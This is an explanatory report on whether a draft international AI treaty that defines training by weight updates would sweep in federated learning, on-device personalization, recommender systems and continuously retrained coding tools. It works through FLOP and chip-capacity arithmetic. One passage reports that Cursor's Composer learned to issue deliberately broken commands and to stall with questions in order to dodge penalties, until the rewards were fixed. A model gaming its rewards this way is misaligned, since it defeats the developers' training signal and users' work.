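# Exempting on-device personalization and federated learning from a treaty that defines AI training by weight updates

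## What does it mean to define AI training by weight updates?

Training is the stage in building an artificial intelligence (AI) model in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights or parameters, until the model does its task well. A weight update is any change that a learning procedure makes to these numbers. In 2025 several groups of researchers and campaigners proposed international agreements to cap the scale of training, mostly because they fear that a powerful enough system could escape human control. Such an agreement has to distinguish training from other computing, and one of the most detailed drafts does so based on whether a computation changes a model's weights.

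Defining training by weight updates covers much more than the work of big laboratories. A phone keyboard that learns its owner's vocabulary may update weights, and so does federated learning, in which many devices help train one shared model while keeping their raw data local. A treaty that uses this definition would need to exempt routine updates without also exempting the training it is meant to stop.

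As of December 2026, the United States and China have no agreed text that defines AI training, and no treaty that defines it by weight updates is in force. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September on a planned series of talks between the two governments, and *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) covers a November understanding on military uses.

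### Weights and gradient steps

A neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, passes data through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). Nobody chooses the weights by hand, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more.

Developers usually find a model's weights by gradient descent. The computer runs an example through the model and measures how wrong the output is, which is called the loss. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. One such update of the weights is called a gradient step.

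Google's *Linear regression*, a lesson for beginners, applies the method to about the smallest model there is: a straight line with two parameters, a weight that sets its slope and a bias that sets its height. Both start at 0. In the numbers that *Linear regression* works through, the gradient for the weight (how fast the loss changes as the weight grows) is −119.7. The learning rate, which sets the length of the step, is 0.01. So:

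new weight = 0 − 0.01 × (−119.7) ≈ 1.2

By the same rule, the bias moves to 0.34, and the loss falls from 303.71 to 170.84. Four more steps reduce it to 42.17. A large language model learns by a refined version of this rule, with billions of weights instead of two.

Unlike training, running a finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change its weights. The computer uses them to calculate a text response to the text it receives. A company can also write longer instructions for a chatbot or connect it to a store of documents without changing the weights, although either step can change what the product does considerably. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction, based on a review of how academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents use the terms "model" and "system". It defines a model as its trained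 parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface.

Developers update a model's weights at several stages. Pre-training comes first and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months to train the model on a very large and varied dataset. Post-training then refines the model. It includes fine-tuning, which continues training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many developers keep fine-tuning a model after release to keep it current, because that is cheaper than repeating pre-training.

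### Counting the arithmetic

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, a count of the additions and multiplications that the computer carries out. For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all of its weights on every piece of text, a simple estimate is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes 6 operations per weight for each token, which is a word or word fragment that the model reads. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, derives the 6 for a single layer. Passing one token forward takes 2 operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backward from the error, using 2 more operations per weight to pass the error to the previous layer and another 2 to calculate how the loss depends on the weight. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes 2 operations per weight per token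 where training takes 6, as How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* also shows. The subtraction that finally changes the weight adds little to the total in a large run, because the computer does it once for a whole batch of tokens.

Training a model with 1 billion parameters once on a text of 1 billion tokens (several thousand books) takes about 6 × 10^9 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^18 FLOP. Running the model on the same text without updating its weights takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP.

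The formula is rough. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compares it with a fuller count for three of Meta's Llama 2 models, and the fuller count is 12 to 20 percent higher. The formula also underestimates the work when a model reads very long passages at once, because part of the work then grows with the square of the passage's length. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, it makes sense to count only the active weights. Errors of this size matter little when a treaty's thresholds differ by a factor of ten or more.

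Reinforcement learning is harder to account for because the model writes answers and receives scores for them before it updates its weights. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to write the answers, another through a reference model for comparison, and the full training computation. By the rule above, that makes 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 operations per parameter per token, and 4 of the 10 come from passes that change no weights. A treaty that counts FLOP has to specify whether those 4 are part of the run.

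### The MIRI draft

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full example treaty with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence, and an expert agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would administer the rules. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

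Article II defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", whether by gradients or by "other search/learning methods". Its examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, large searches over training settings that update parameters, and self-play, in which a system learns by competing with itself. The definition has no minimum size and applies regardless of who does the training, on what machine, or for what purpose. Only the word "optimizes" narrows it. Rounding a model's weights to save memory changes them without optimizing anything, so it seems to fall outside the definition. Because the run is the whole process, the definition most naturally includes the steps in which a model writes answers during reinforcement learning, though the draft does not say so explicitly.

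The same article defines post-training as a training run that comes after a model's pre-training. The draft also counts any training of an AI created before the agreement took effect as post-training. A company that resumed the unfinished pre-training of an older model would therefore be doing post-training under the draft, and the tighter limit for post-training would apply.

Under the draft treaty, training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no report or approval. Above that level (the Monitored Threshold), a developer must report the run beforehand, hand over code and data for review, and obtain written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The draft bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP (the Strict Post-training Threshold) and all training above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold). The Coalition Technical Body could also grant carveouts for activities it judged safe, such as medical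 technology or self-driving vehicles.

The draft counts either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, to keep developers from lowering the total by using less precise numbers.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do. They chose to limit FLOP because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and after training it may be too late. In MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, they add that developers can estimate FLOP in advance, that outsiders can check it by monitoring chips, and that it tracks cost and, loosely, capability. They acknowledge that better data or algorithms can produce a stronger model with fewer operations, that researchers understand the effect of post-training much less well than that of pre-training, and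 that the counting rules are still ambiguous in places.

The case for 10^22 operations is mainly practical. Sixteen H100s, Nvidia data-center chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to do that many, so a hobbyist would not get there by accident. Sixteen H100s is also the largest set of chips the draft leaves outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues write that models trained at this scale have so far looked harmless, but that progress in algorithms could change this. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, describes the aim as stopping superintelligence "while excluding most household and personal use".

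The post-training limit is meant for models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many were already public or soon would be. No treaty could stop people from using those models, but one might still stop people from making large changes to them.

MIRI justifies the ban at 10^24 FLOP as a precaution, acknowledging that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need. It estimates that a training run of that size costs roughly a million dollars. The threshold is a little below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. The gap is meant as a buffer, since the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year, and MIRI thinks the recent pace is faster. After two years at the threefold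 rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce what had previously taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI calls its choice a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins, will not be enough for superintelligence. The threshold is an informed guess, and the Coalition Technical Body could change it under the draft.

### Thresholds in rival proposals

Other drafters have guessed quite different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and their verification. Four set no threshold because they cover methods of checking compliance and leave the rules to others. The four that do set one are the MIRI draft and three more from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*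 by Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Bans training above | Limit on post-training | License or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | banned above 10^23 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | license for changes that add capability | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | none given | 10^25 FLOP |

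The thresholds for bans differ by up to a factor of 1,000, as do the thresholds for oversight. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A new run of that size would be illegal under the MIRI draft but would fall below every FLOP threshold in the other three. Miotti and Aguirre also limit computing speed, with bans at 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second respectively, which restricts how fast anyone could reach a given FLOP total.

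Miotti and colleagues would require a license for a change to an existing model if it makes the model more capable, however many operations the change takes. This test is closer to the drafters' concern and would presumably exempt most routine updates, but someone has to judge in each case whether a capability has grown. Checking only whether the weights changed avoids that judgment.

### What the test catches and what it misses

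Drafters have good reasons to like a weight-update test, which covers post-training as well as pre-training. A rule confined to pre-training would have missed much of the recent progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Post-training can also require few resources. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. A definition that named particular techniques would also encourage developers to invent others. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about their definition of AI, which they kept broad because a ban on machine learning alone might push researchers toward other ways of building superintelligence.

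The test also lets people keep running the models they already have, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. *Article II* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same definition of a training run, and it expressly excludes prompting and other methods that do not alter parameters from what it calls methods used to create frontier models. Allowing continued use matters politically because hundreds of millions of people use AI. It also matters for enforcement, as Scher and colleagues argue that controls on inference would have to be more invasive than controls on training.

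*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) proposes that a legal definition should, among other things, be precise, so that one can tell clearly whether a case falls under it, and practicable, so that finding out takes little effort. Defining AI training by weight updates does well on precision, because a learning procedure either changed the weights or did not, and nobody has to decide what intelligence means. How practicable the definition is depends on who holds the model.

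A definition should also be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive, and for a treaty on superintelligence, the weight-update test is both. A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that the rule's objective gives no reason to regulate, which lawyers often call overbreadth. It is under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that the objective requires it to cover. Because both depend on the rule's purpose, the same definition can be too broad for one treaty and about right for another.

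Defining training by weight updates is too narrow because a model can become more capable without any change to its weights. Reasoning systems do better on hard problems by working through more intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can add software to a finished model that lets it plan and use tools. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that gains from inference could undermine a plan that relies on limiting large training runs, and they expect their proposed agreement to suffice only if governments adopt it soon.

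Defining training by weight updates is too broad because the words "optimizes an AI's parameters" apply to a phone as well as a laboratory. The notes to the MIRI draft describe its definition of AI as "possibly too broad" and say it should not cover spellcheckers or image recognition. A narrower definition of AI would help with those two. It would help less with a keyboard that runs a small language model and learns from what its owner types, because such a model is AI on almost any definition and the learning updates its weights. In the MIRI draft, only the number of operations separates that keyboard from a laboratory's training run.

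## Which everyday products change model weights?

Some products that seem to learn from their users never change a model's weights. When a phone keyboard remembers a name, it may only have added the name to a list. *Gboard beta hints at a smarter Rambler that learns your words and contact names* (Rao, 2026) reports evidence from a test version of Gboard, Google's keyboard app, that its voice typing may soon remember words the user corrects and names from the user's contacts. Storing them in a dictionary would be enough. But Google also trains Gboard's language models on what people type, which does change their weights.

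Four common reasons a product's weights keep changing are learning from typing, adapting a model to one person on that person's device, keeping a recommender system up to date, and tuning business software to a customer or to its users' reactions.

### One round of federated learning

Gboard learns from typing by federated learning, which improves one shared model in many short rounds. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, describe how a round works at Google:

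1. A central computer, the aggregation server, picks a group of available devices, from hundreds to thousands. A phone is usually available only while it is charging and on an unmetered network.
2. Each phone downloads the latest saved version of the shared model, called a checkpoint.
3. Each phone trains its copy on the text stored on that phone. It splits the text into small batches and takes a gradient step on each.
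4. The phone subtracts the weights it downloaded from the weights it ended up with, and uploads the differences. The text stays on the phone.
5. The server averages the differences from all the phones and uses the average to adjust the shared model, which gives a new checkpoint.
6. The next round starts from that checkpoint, mostly with other phones.

If a weight is 1.00 and three phones return changes of +0.10, −0.02 and +0.04, the server adds the average change, +0.04, and the weight becomes 1.04. The server does the same for every weight in the model, averaging changes from thousands of phones.

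After enough rounds of federated learning, Google compresses the final checkpoint, tests it and sends it to Gboard's users. Until then, a phone that took part in the training keeps using the older model for suggestions, so the training changes only a working copy of the weights on the phone. The new model isn't personalized, because everyone who receives it gets the same weights.

An uploaded update can still reveal something about the text behind it, so Google adds protections. Each phone shrinks any update that exceeds a set size, and the server adds random noise when it combines the updates. These steps give differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the finished model would be almost the same if any one device's data were missing. For some models, Google also uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined update to the server.

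### Gboard's models

The language models that Google trains this way are tiny by current standards. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, report on more than twenty of them. Some suggest the next word, and others re-rank the candidate words while a person is still typing. All use the same simple design, a single layer of 670 units, and differ mainly in vocabulary:

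| Vocabulary | Parameters |
|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 2.4 million |
| 20,000 words | 4.4 million |
| 30,000 words | 6.4 million |

Most of the model's parameters are for its vocabulary. It stores 96 numbers for each word it can read and another 96 for each word it can suggest, so 10,000 more words add 2 × 96 × 10,000 ≈ 1.9 million parameters. Google has trained even smaller models by federated learning, including one with about 1,000 parameters that helps decide whether to trigger a correction as a person types.

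Each round in the 2023 work needed at least 6,500 phones. The number of rounds ranged from 430, for a model that re-ranks words in European Portuguese, to 3,600, for next-word suggestions in Brazilian Portuguese. The Brazilian model therefore took at least 3,600 × 6,500 = 23.4 million phone contributions, from an estimated 16.6 million phones. Google's timer kept each phone out for six days after it took part, and no phone contributed to it more than three times. Only about 830,000 phones were available for European Portuguese, and some of them contributed seven times.

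Google first trains each model conventionally on public web pages, which reduces the later federated training on phones by about 1,000 rounds. The federated rounds are therefore closer to fine-tuning than to training a model from scratch. In five European languages or regional variants, suggestions became 7.7 to 12.5 percent more accurate when the new next-word models replaced older ones based on counts of word sequences.

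A more recent English model for Google's keyboard went through 8,616 rounds of federated training in 85 days, about one every 14 minutes. A Japanese model went through 3,000 rounds in 38 days, about one every 18 minutes. Users get new models far less often because Google ships only the final result of training. A rule that counts weight updates would therefore give a much higher total for the same keyboard than a rule that counts released models.

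Federated learning on phones has been limited to small models. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025), a Google paper, puts the reliable limit for production systems with differential privacy at about 10 million parameters. For much larger models, the main obstacle is memory. According to *CooperLLM* (Sun and Li, 2026), fine-tuning all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model on passages of about 1,000 tokens takes more than 100 GB. Training only an adapter, a small set of weights added to a fixed model, still takes about 25 GB, while phones have between 4 and 16 GB. Sun and Li emulated 200 devices with between 4 and 64 GB of memory. Only a quarter could train such an adapter, and none could fine-tune the full model.

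CooperLLM, so far a research prototype, lets phones help train a model without running the memory-intensive backward pass. Each phone makes small random changes to the model's weights, runs the model forward and measures how the loss changes. It sends the loss to a nearby server, which works out the update. Random changes alone make training slow and imprecise, so a data center trains the same model on public data and sends hints about which changes to try. The method reduced memory use on the devices by up to 86 percent. Phones can therefore contribute to training without calculating a gradient, a case that the MIRI draft's definition covers.

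According to *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025), all of Gboard's production language models trained on user data use federated learning with differential privacy. The keyboard's proofreading feature instead uses a large language model, which Google fine-tunes on artificial sentences written by another large model. The small federated models help to score these sentences, so that those resembling real typing count for more. What people type therefore has some influence on the large model, although no phone updates its weights.

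Apple also built a federated learning system, which trains models for its QuickType keyboard and Siri's speech recognition. Hospitals have used the method to train models on medical records, and banks have used it to detect fraud. The hospital and bank projects involve a few institutions with their own servers rather than millions of phones, so the limits on memory and battery don't apply.

### Google's training leaves the phone

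On October 2, 2026, Google Research announced in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* a system that moves most of the computation from phones to servers. The details are in a paper of the same name by Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026). A phone now prepares its training examples, encrypts them and uploads them once. A separate key service releases the decryption keys only to programs that Google has published in advance. These programs run inside trusted execution environments, areas of a processor meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading their contents. The servers then run every round of training.

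The change speeds up training because the server no longer has to wait for phones. With the old system, 35.5 million phones were available at some point during the Japanese model's 38 days of training, but only 8.5 million contributed. Many never received any work, and others had to stop partway, for example because someone unplugged the phone. With the new system, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

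Google also trained an English model in three weeks with the new system, while the previous model had taken two months. In a test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed as fast with the new model as with the old one, and the limit on how much the model could reveal about any one device was about three times as strict. The experiments needed as few as 14 machines.

A phone in the new system does not update weights. The largest model that Google has trained with this system so far has 10 million parameters, about the same as the old limit, but phone memory no longer limits model size. Daly and colleagues write that much larger models may need graphics chips inside the protected environments and faster links between the machines. A company can add both, so the small size of Gboard's models is a weaker guide to the future than it was when every phone had to do part of the training.

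The meaning of "federated learning" has also changed. It originally meant that raw data stayed on the devices, and most people still use it that way. Google's new system uploads the raw data in encrypted form. Daly and colleagues still call this federated learning, following a definition that several of them proposed in 2024. That definition requires participants to keep control over their data, which programs may use it, and how those programs anonymize the results, regardless of where the computing takes place. A treaty that exempted "federated learning" without defining it could therefore cover both computing spread across millions of phones and computing in a data center.

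### Personalizing a model on one phone

On-device personalization produces a different model for each person, which nobody else needs to receive. For large language models, it is still at the research stage. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) reports that iPhones and Android phones now ship with a language model, but that every user gets identical weights. The phone personalizes answers by adding relevant messages or notes to the prompt, which, like Gboard's word list, doesn't change the model.

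Researchers tested whether an iPhone 17 Pro could fine-tune SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Updating all of the weights would have needed far too much memory, so they stored each original weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16 and recalculated some intermediate results during training instead of storing them. Most importantly, they trained only an adapter.

The type of adapter they used is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model consists largely of big grids of weights, called matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

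new matrix = W + B × A

If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it holds 4 million weights. At rank 8 (the shared inner dimension of the two thin matrices), B is 2,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 2,000, so together they hold 32,000 weights, 0.8 percent as many as W. Training changes only B and A. Developers can keep the adapter as a separate file or add it to W afterwards, which produces a model that looks like any other.

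Training even a small adapter takes substantial computation, because every step runs the text forward and backward through the whole 3-billion-parameter model. By the count in the previous section, training takes 6 operations per weight for each token, and freezing the weights removes only the 2 that calculate how the loss depends on each weight. Recalculating intermediate results to save memory adds about 2 back. The adapter itself accounted for only 4 to 7 percent of the time in each step. A phone is therefore training "a small model" only if one counts just the weights that change, rather than all the weights used in the computation.

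A server first trained an adapter on many users' records to teach the model the task, and Geyko and colleagues merged this adapter into the model. The phone then trained a second adapter on one person's history. For the main measurements, the phone went through that person's product reviews and ratings three times.

| Reviews in the history | Tokens processed | Time, plugged in | Result on battery |
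|---|---|---|---|
| 405 | 0.64 million | 1.9 hours | Finished on 47% of a charge |
| 550 | 1.11 million | 3.5 hours | Finished on 80% of a charge |
| 987 | 2.35 million | 7.2 hours | Shut down 55% of the way through |

The shortest history took slightly less time on battery, 1.74 hours. Time and energy both rose in proportion to the amount of text, at roughly 0.01 seconds and 0.04 joules per token, so an app could predict both before starting a run.

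Heat limited the training speed. A cold phone processed 166 tokens a second, but within minutes it slowed down to avoid overheating and settled at 83 to 89 tokens a second for the rest of the run. Geyko and colleagues tried short pauses after every step and ten-minute bursts of training with rests in between, but every schedule completed less work per hour than continuous training. An idle phone recovered most of its speed within six minutes but lost it again almost as soon as training resumed.

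The iPhone's operating system has two other limits that would matter for a product. It stops an app that uses more than about 6 GB of memory, which was enough for the 3-billion-parameter model but not for an 8-billion-parameter model on passages of a useful length. It also didn't let the app train on the graphics processor in the background, so the app had to stay open with the screen on. A phone could in principle train overnight while charging, the way it runs backups, but the iPhone doesn't currently let apps train for hours that way.

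To compare the phone with a server, Geyko and colleagues trained adapters for 100 people to tag movies as each person would. Accuracy on the phone rose from 36.6 to 48.6 percent, almost exactly as much as on a server. These histories were shorter, and half of the adapters took three minutes or less to train. Most of the gain went to the eight people with at least 100 past records, who gained 17 points on average, while groups with shorter histories gained between 0 and 4. On a server, the same method improved news categorization and headline writing by less than one point each and slightly worsened two other tasks. Adding a few relevant records to the prompt, which changes no weights, gave larger and more consistent gains. Companies may have little reason to train on the phone until people have long histories stored in a form that a model can learn from.

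The state of the software also suggests that hardly anyone has been training models on-device. MLX, Apple's toolkit for running and training models on its own chips, included fast code for the backward pass, but the code contained errors and no part of the toolkit called it. According to Geyko and colleagues, nobody noticed the errors because no training workload had used the code. Their repair shortened a full training run from 2.55 to 1.74 hours. Of the ten other software packages they examined in August 2026, nine had no fast code for the backward pass.

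Research on Android phones is at a similar stage. In *MobileFineTuner*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13 earlier methods for fine-tuning language models on private data and found that researchers had tested only two of them on phones. Seven relied on simulations, and four used other hardware such as small developer boards and PCs. The team then wrote an open-source toolkit that fine-tunes small versions of models such as Google's Gemma 3 directly on a phone. They used it to build a health assistant that learns from one person's sleep, heart rate, walking and screen time while the records stay on the phone. Such a toolkit lets developers add training to an ordinary app without writing the software from scratch. For now, though, a treaty covering personal language models would mainly affect products that companies might build, not ones that people already use.

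### Recommender systems

Recommender systems choose the videos, products and advertisements that people see next. Unlike personal language models, they are already widely used, and companies have a strong reason to retrain them constantly. A model last trained a month ago can't reflect a video uploaded this morning, or that someone who looked at tents an hour ago may want to see more.

The parts of the model that change most are its embedding tables. An embedding is a row of numbers that represents one user or one item, and training adjusts these numbers like any other weights. Here is a toy example with two numbers in each row. Suppose that a user's row is (0.5, 1.0) and a video's row is (0.8, 0.2). The system multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results to predict how likely the user is to watch the video to the end:

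0.5 × 0.8 + 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.6

The user does watch to the end, so the right answer was 1. With squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient step changes the user's row to about (0.56, 1.02) and the video's row to (0.84, 0.28). The prediction for this pair rises from 0.6 to about 0.76, and the prediction for this video also rises for users with similar rows. Real systems use much longer rows and feed them through a neural network instead of only multiplying them, but they learn from clicks and viewing times in the same way.

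The tables grow with the number of users and items, not with the difficulty of the task. A service that keeps 64 numbers for each of 1 billion users would have 64 billion weights for users alone. That is 10,000 times the size of Gboard's largest model in 2023 and more than 20 times the size of the model that Geyko and colleagues trained on a phone. But most of those weights are not in use at any moment. One view of one video changes only the rows for that user and that video, along with the much smaller neural network that all users share. A recommender can therefore have many weights but do little arithmetic for each example, so the formula from the previous section gives far too high a total unless one counts only the active weights.

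Training a recommender also has no natural end point. A language model's pre-training finishes on some date, and the developer can add up the operations. A recommender that learns from each day's clicks keeps updating the previous day's weights, perhaps for years, so its total FLOP depends on whether one counts a day, a year or everything since the system started.

The company that runs a recommender holds all its weights. The personal part is a row for each user in the company's table, and the shared part learns from all users at once. This is the opposite of personalization on a phone, though both give each person different results.

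### Models tuned for one customer

Businesses often want a general model to follow their own style or vocabulary. An insurer might collect several thousand past customer questions with staff-approved answers and have a model provider fine-tune a language model on them. The provider can train an adapter and leave the large model unchanged, so many customers can share one copy of the large model while the provider loads the right adapter for each request. If the large model's weights are public, the insurer can also train and keep the adapter on its own machines.

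Customers repeat these updates only occasionally, when they have enough new examples or when the provider replaces the underlying model and the old adapter no longer fits. The provider does not normally combine one customer's changes with another's, since customers pay to keep their data apart.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether a product was customized by fine-tuning or by another method. A tool that answers questions about an insurer's policies might have learned them through training, or it might look them up in a document store each time without changing its weights. Two competing products could give similar answers, and a definition based on weight updates would cover only one of them.

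### Coding tools that learn from their users

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains some of its models several times a day on how programmers respond to them. It began with Tab, a feature that predicts the programmer's next edit and suggests it. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model behind Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. Each time a programmer accepted or ignored a suggestion, the company got evidence about whether the model had been right to show it.

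Cursor turned these reactions into a reward for reinforcement learning. In a simplified version that the post works through, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 and a rejected one costs 0.25, while showing nothing earns 0. If the chance that the programmer accepts is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for a suggestion is positive only when the chance that the programmer accepts it is above 25 percent, so a model that maximizes the reward will make no suggestion when the chance is lower. Cursor retrained the model itself instead of training a separate filter to block poor suggestions. The retrained model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28 percent larger share of them.

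The method needs frequent releases because its training data must come from the version of the model being improved. After each update, Cursor has to release the new version to users before it can update the model again. In 2025, releasing a checkpoint and gathering enough data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

By March 2026 Cursor was using the same approach for Composer, a larger model that writes and edits code by itself and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates all the model's weights, not just an adapter, tests the new version, and releases it if the results are not noticeably worse.

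These updates produce modest gains, which are still worthwhile when a company can repeat the process several times a day. In Cursor's tests on users of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

Frequent updates can also change a model in ways that nobody intended. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer issued a malformed command, so the model received no penalty for them and learned to issue broken commands on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written, and its rate of editing code began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed both problems and corrected the rewards. These faults were not steps toward superintelligence, but they show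 why drafters might hesitate to treat every routine update as harmless. Similar problems are unlikely in a keyboard model that has a few million weights and only predicts words.

Cursor's posts don't give the size of Tab or Composer 1.5. Cursor says the later Composer 2 and 2.5 start from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations or kinds of work. That would combine fine-tuning for one customer with continuous retraining on user behavior, which business tools now do separately.

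The table below compares the four practices. Business tools have two rows because fine-tuning for a customer keeps each customer's updates separate, while Cursor's method pools them.

| Practice | Who holds the weights | Combined across users? | Model size | How often weights change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning (Gboard) | Google, with copies on users' phones | Yes | Up to about 10 million parameters | Roughly every 15 minutes during training on phones; users get a new model after weeks or months |
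| On-device personalization of language models (research) | The phone's owner | No | An adapter of a few megabytes on a model with 3 billion parameters | Whenever the owner has enough new data; a run takes minutes to hours |
| Recommender systems | The company that runs the service | Yes | Can reach billions of parameters, mostly in embedding tables | Continuously |
| Business tools: fine-tuning for one customer | The provider, or the customer if the model is open | No | A small adapter on a large model | Occasionally, when the customer has new examples |
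| Business tools: coding tools (Cursor) | Cursor | Yes | Not public for Tab or Composer 1.5 | About every 2 hours for Tab in 2025, and every 5 hours for Composer in 2026 |

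## What would the definition forbid if read literally?

Read literally, the MIRI draft would let Google keep training its keyboard models on people's phones, but it would also require those phones to sit in a monitored facility. The definition of a training run causes little trouble by itself, because a keyboard model needs too little computation to reach the draft's limits. The trouble comes from the articles on chips, training data and research, which are meant to stop people from hiding large training runs.

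### The training run

Gboard's language models count as AI under Article II, which defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring "cognition, planning, learning, or taking actions" and includes systems that improve with experience. Federated learning is a training run because it optimizes the models' parameters. The definition doesn't specify whether the run is one phone's share of a round, the whole round, or all 3,600 rounds that Google needed for Brazilian Portuguese. The total FLOP depends on which of these counts as the run, but the definition applies in every case.

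Google trains each Gboard model on public web pages before continuing the training on phones, so the work on phones probably counts as post-training, which the draft bans above 10^23 FLOP. Neither that limit nor the Monitored Threshold affects Gboard today. Article IV(3) allows training runs below 10^22 FLOP "without oversight or approval", and training a model with a few million parameters takes far less than that, even counting the work of every phone. Under Article IV alone, Google could keep training its keyboard models without telling anyone.

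### How phones become a chip cluster

Article V requires each country to put every "covered chip cluster" in a facility that it has declared to the Coalition Technical Body. A covered chip cluster is a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Monitoring these clusters makes it hard to train a large model on hardware that inspectors don't know about.

The definition includes phones because it counts neural processing units (NPUs), the parts of phone chips that run neural networks quickly, as AI chips. Chips form a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Phones in federated learning are far apart and have slow connections, but they meet the third condition because they work on one training run through Google's server.

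The draft measures computing capacity by a score called Total Processing Performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bits per number

The formula counts each multiply-accumulate operation twice because it is a multiplication followed by an addition. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The limit is 253,184, the combined score of sixteen H100s.

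According to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro* (2026), the iPhone's Neural Engine, which is Apple's NPU, has stayed at about 35 trillion operations a second. Manufacturers usually quote such figures for 8-bit numbers. On that assumption, the phone performs 17.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second:

2 × 17.5 × 8 = 280

253,184 ÷ 280 ≈ 904.2

The 905th phone therefore puts the group over the limit. The version of the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website rounds the H100's speed up slightly and sets the limit at 253,440, so under that version it would take 906 phones.

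Fewer phones are needed to reach the limit if they are newer. Apple (2026) announced a dual Neural Engine for the iPhone 18 Pro in September, and *Apple A20 Pro* (KNTS) reports the company's claim that the new chip offers twice the AI processing of the previous one. If that means 70 trillion operations a second, 453 phones would reach the limit. These calculations leave out the phones' graphics processors, which Article II also lists.

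Each round of Gboard's federated training in 2023 needed at least 6,500 phones. If each scored 280, the total would be 1.82 million, about seven times the limit. Many of those phones have slower chips than an iPhone, but a round would still exceed the limit if the average phone scored at least 39, or about 5 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

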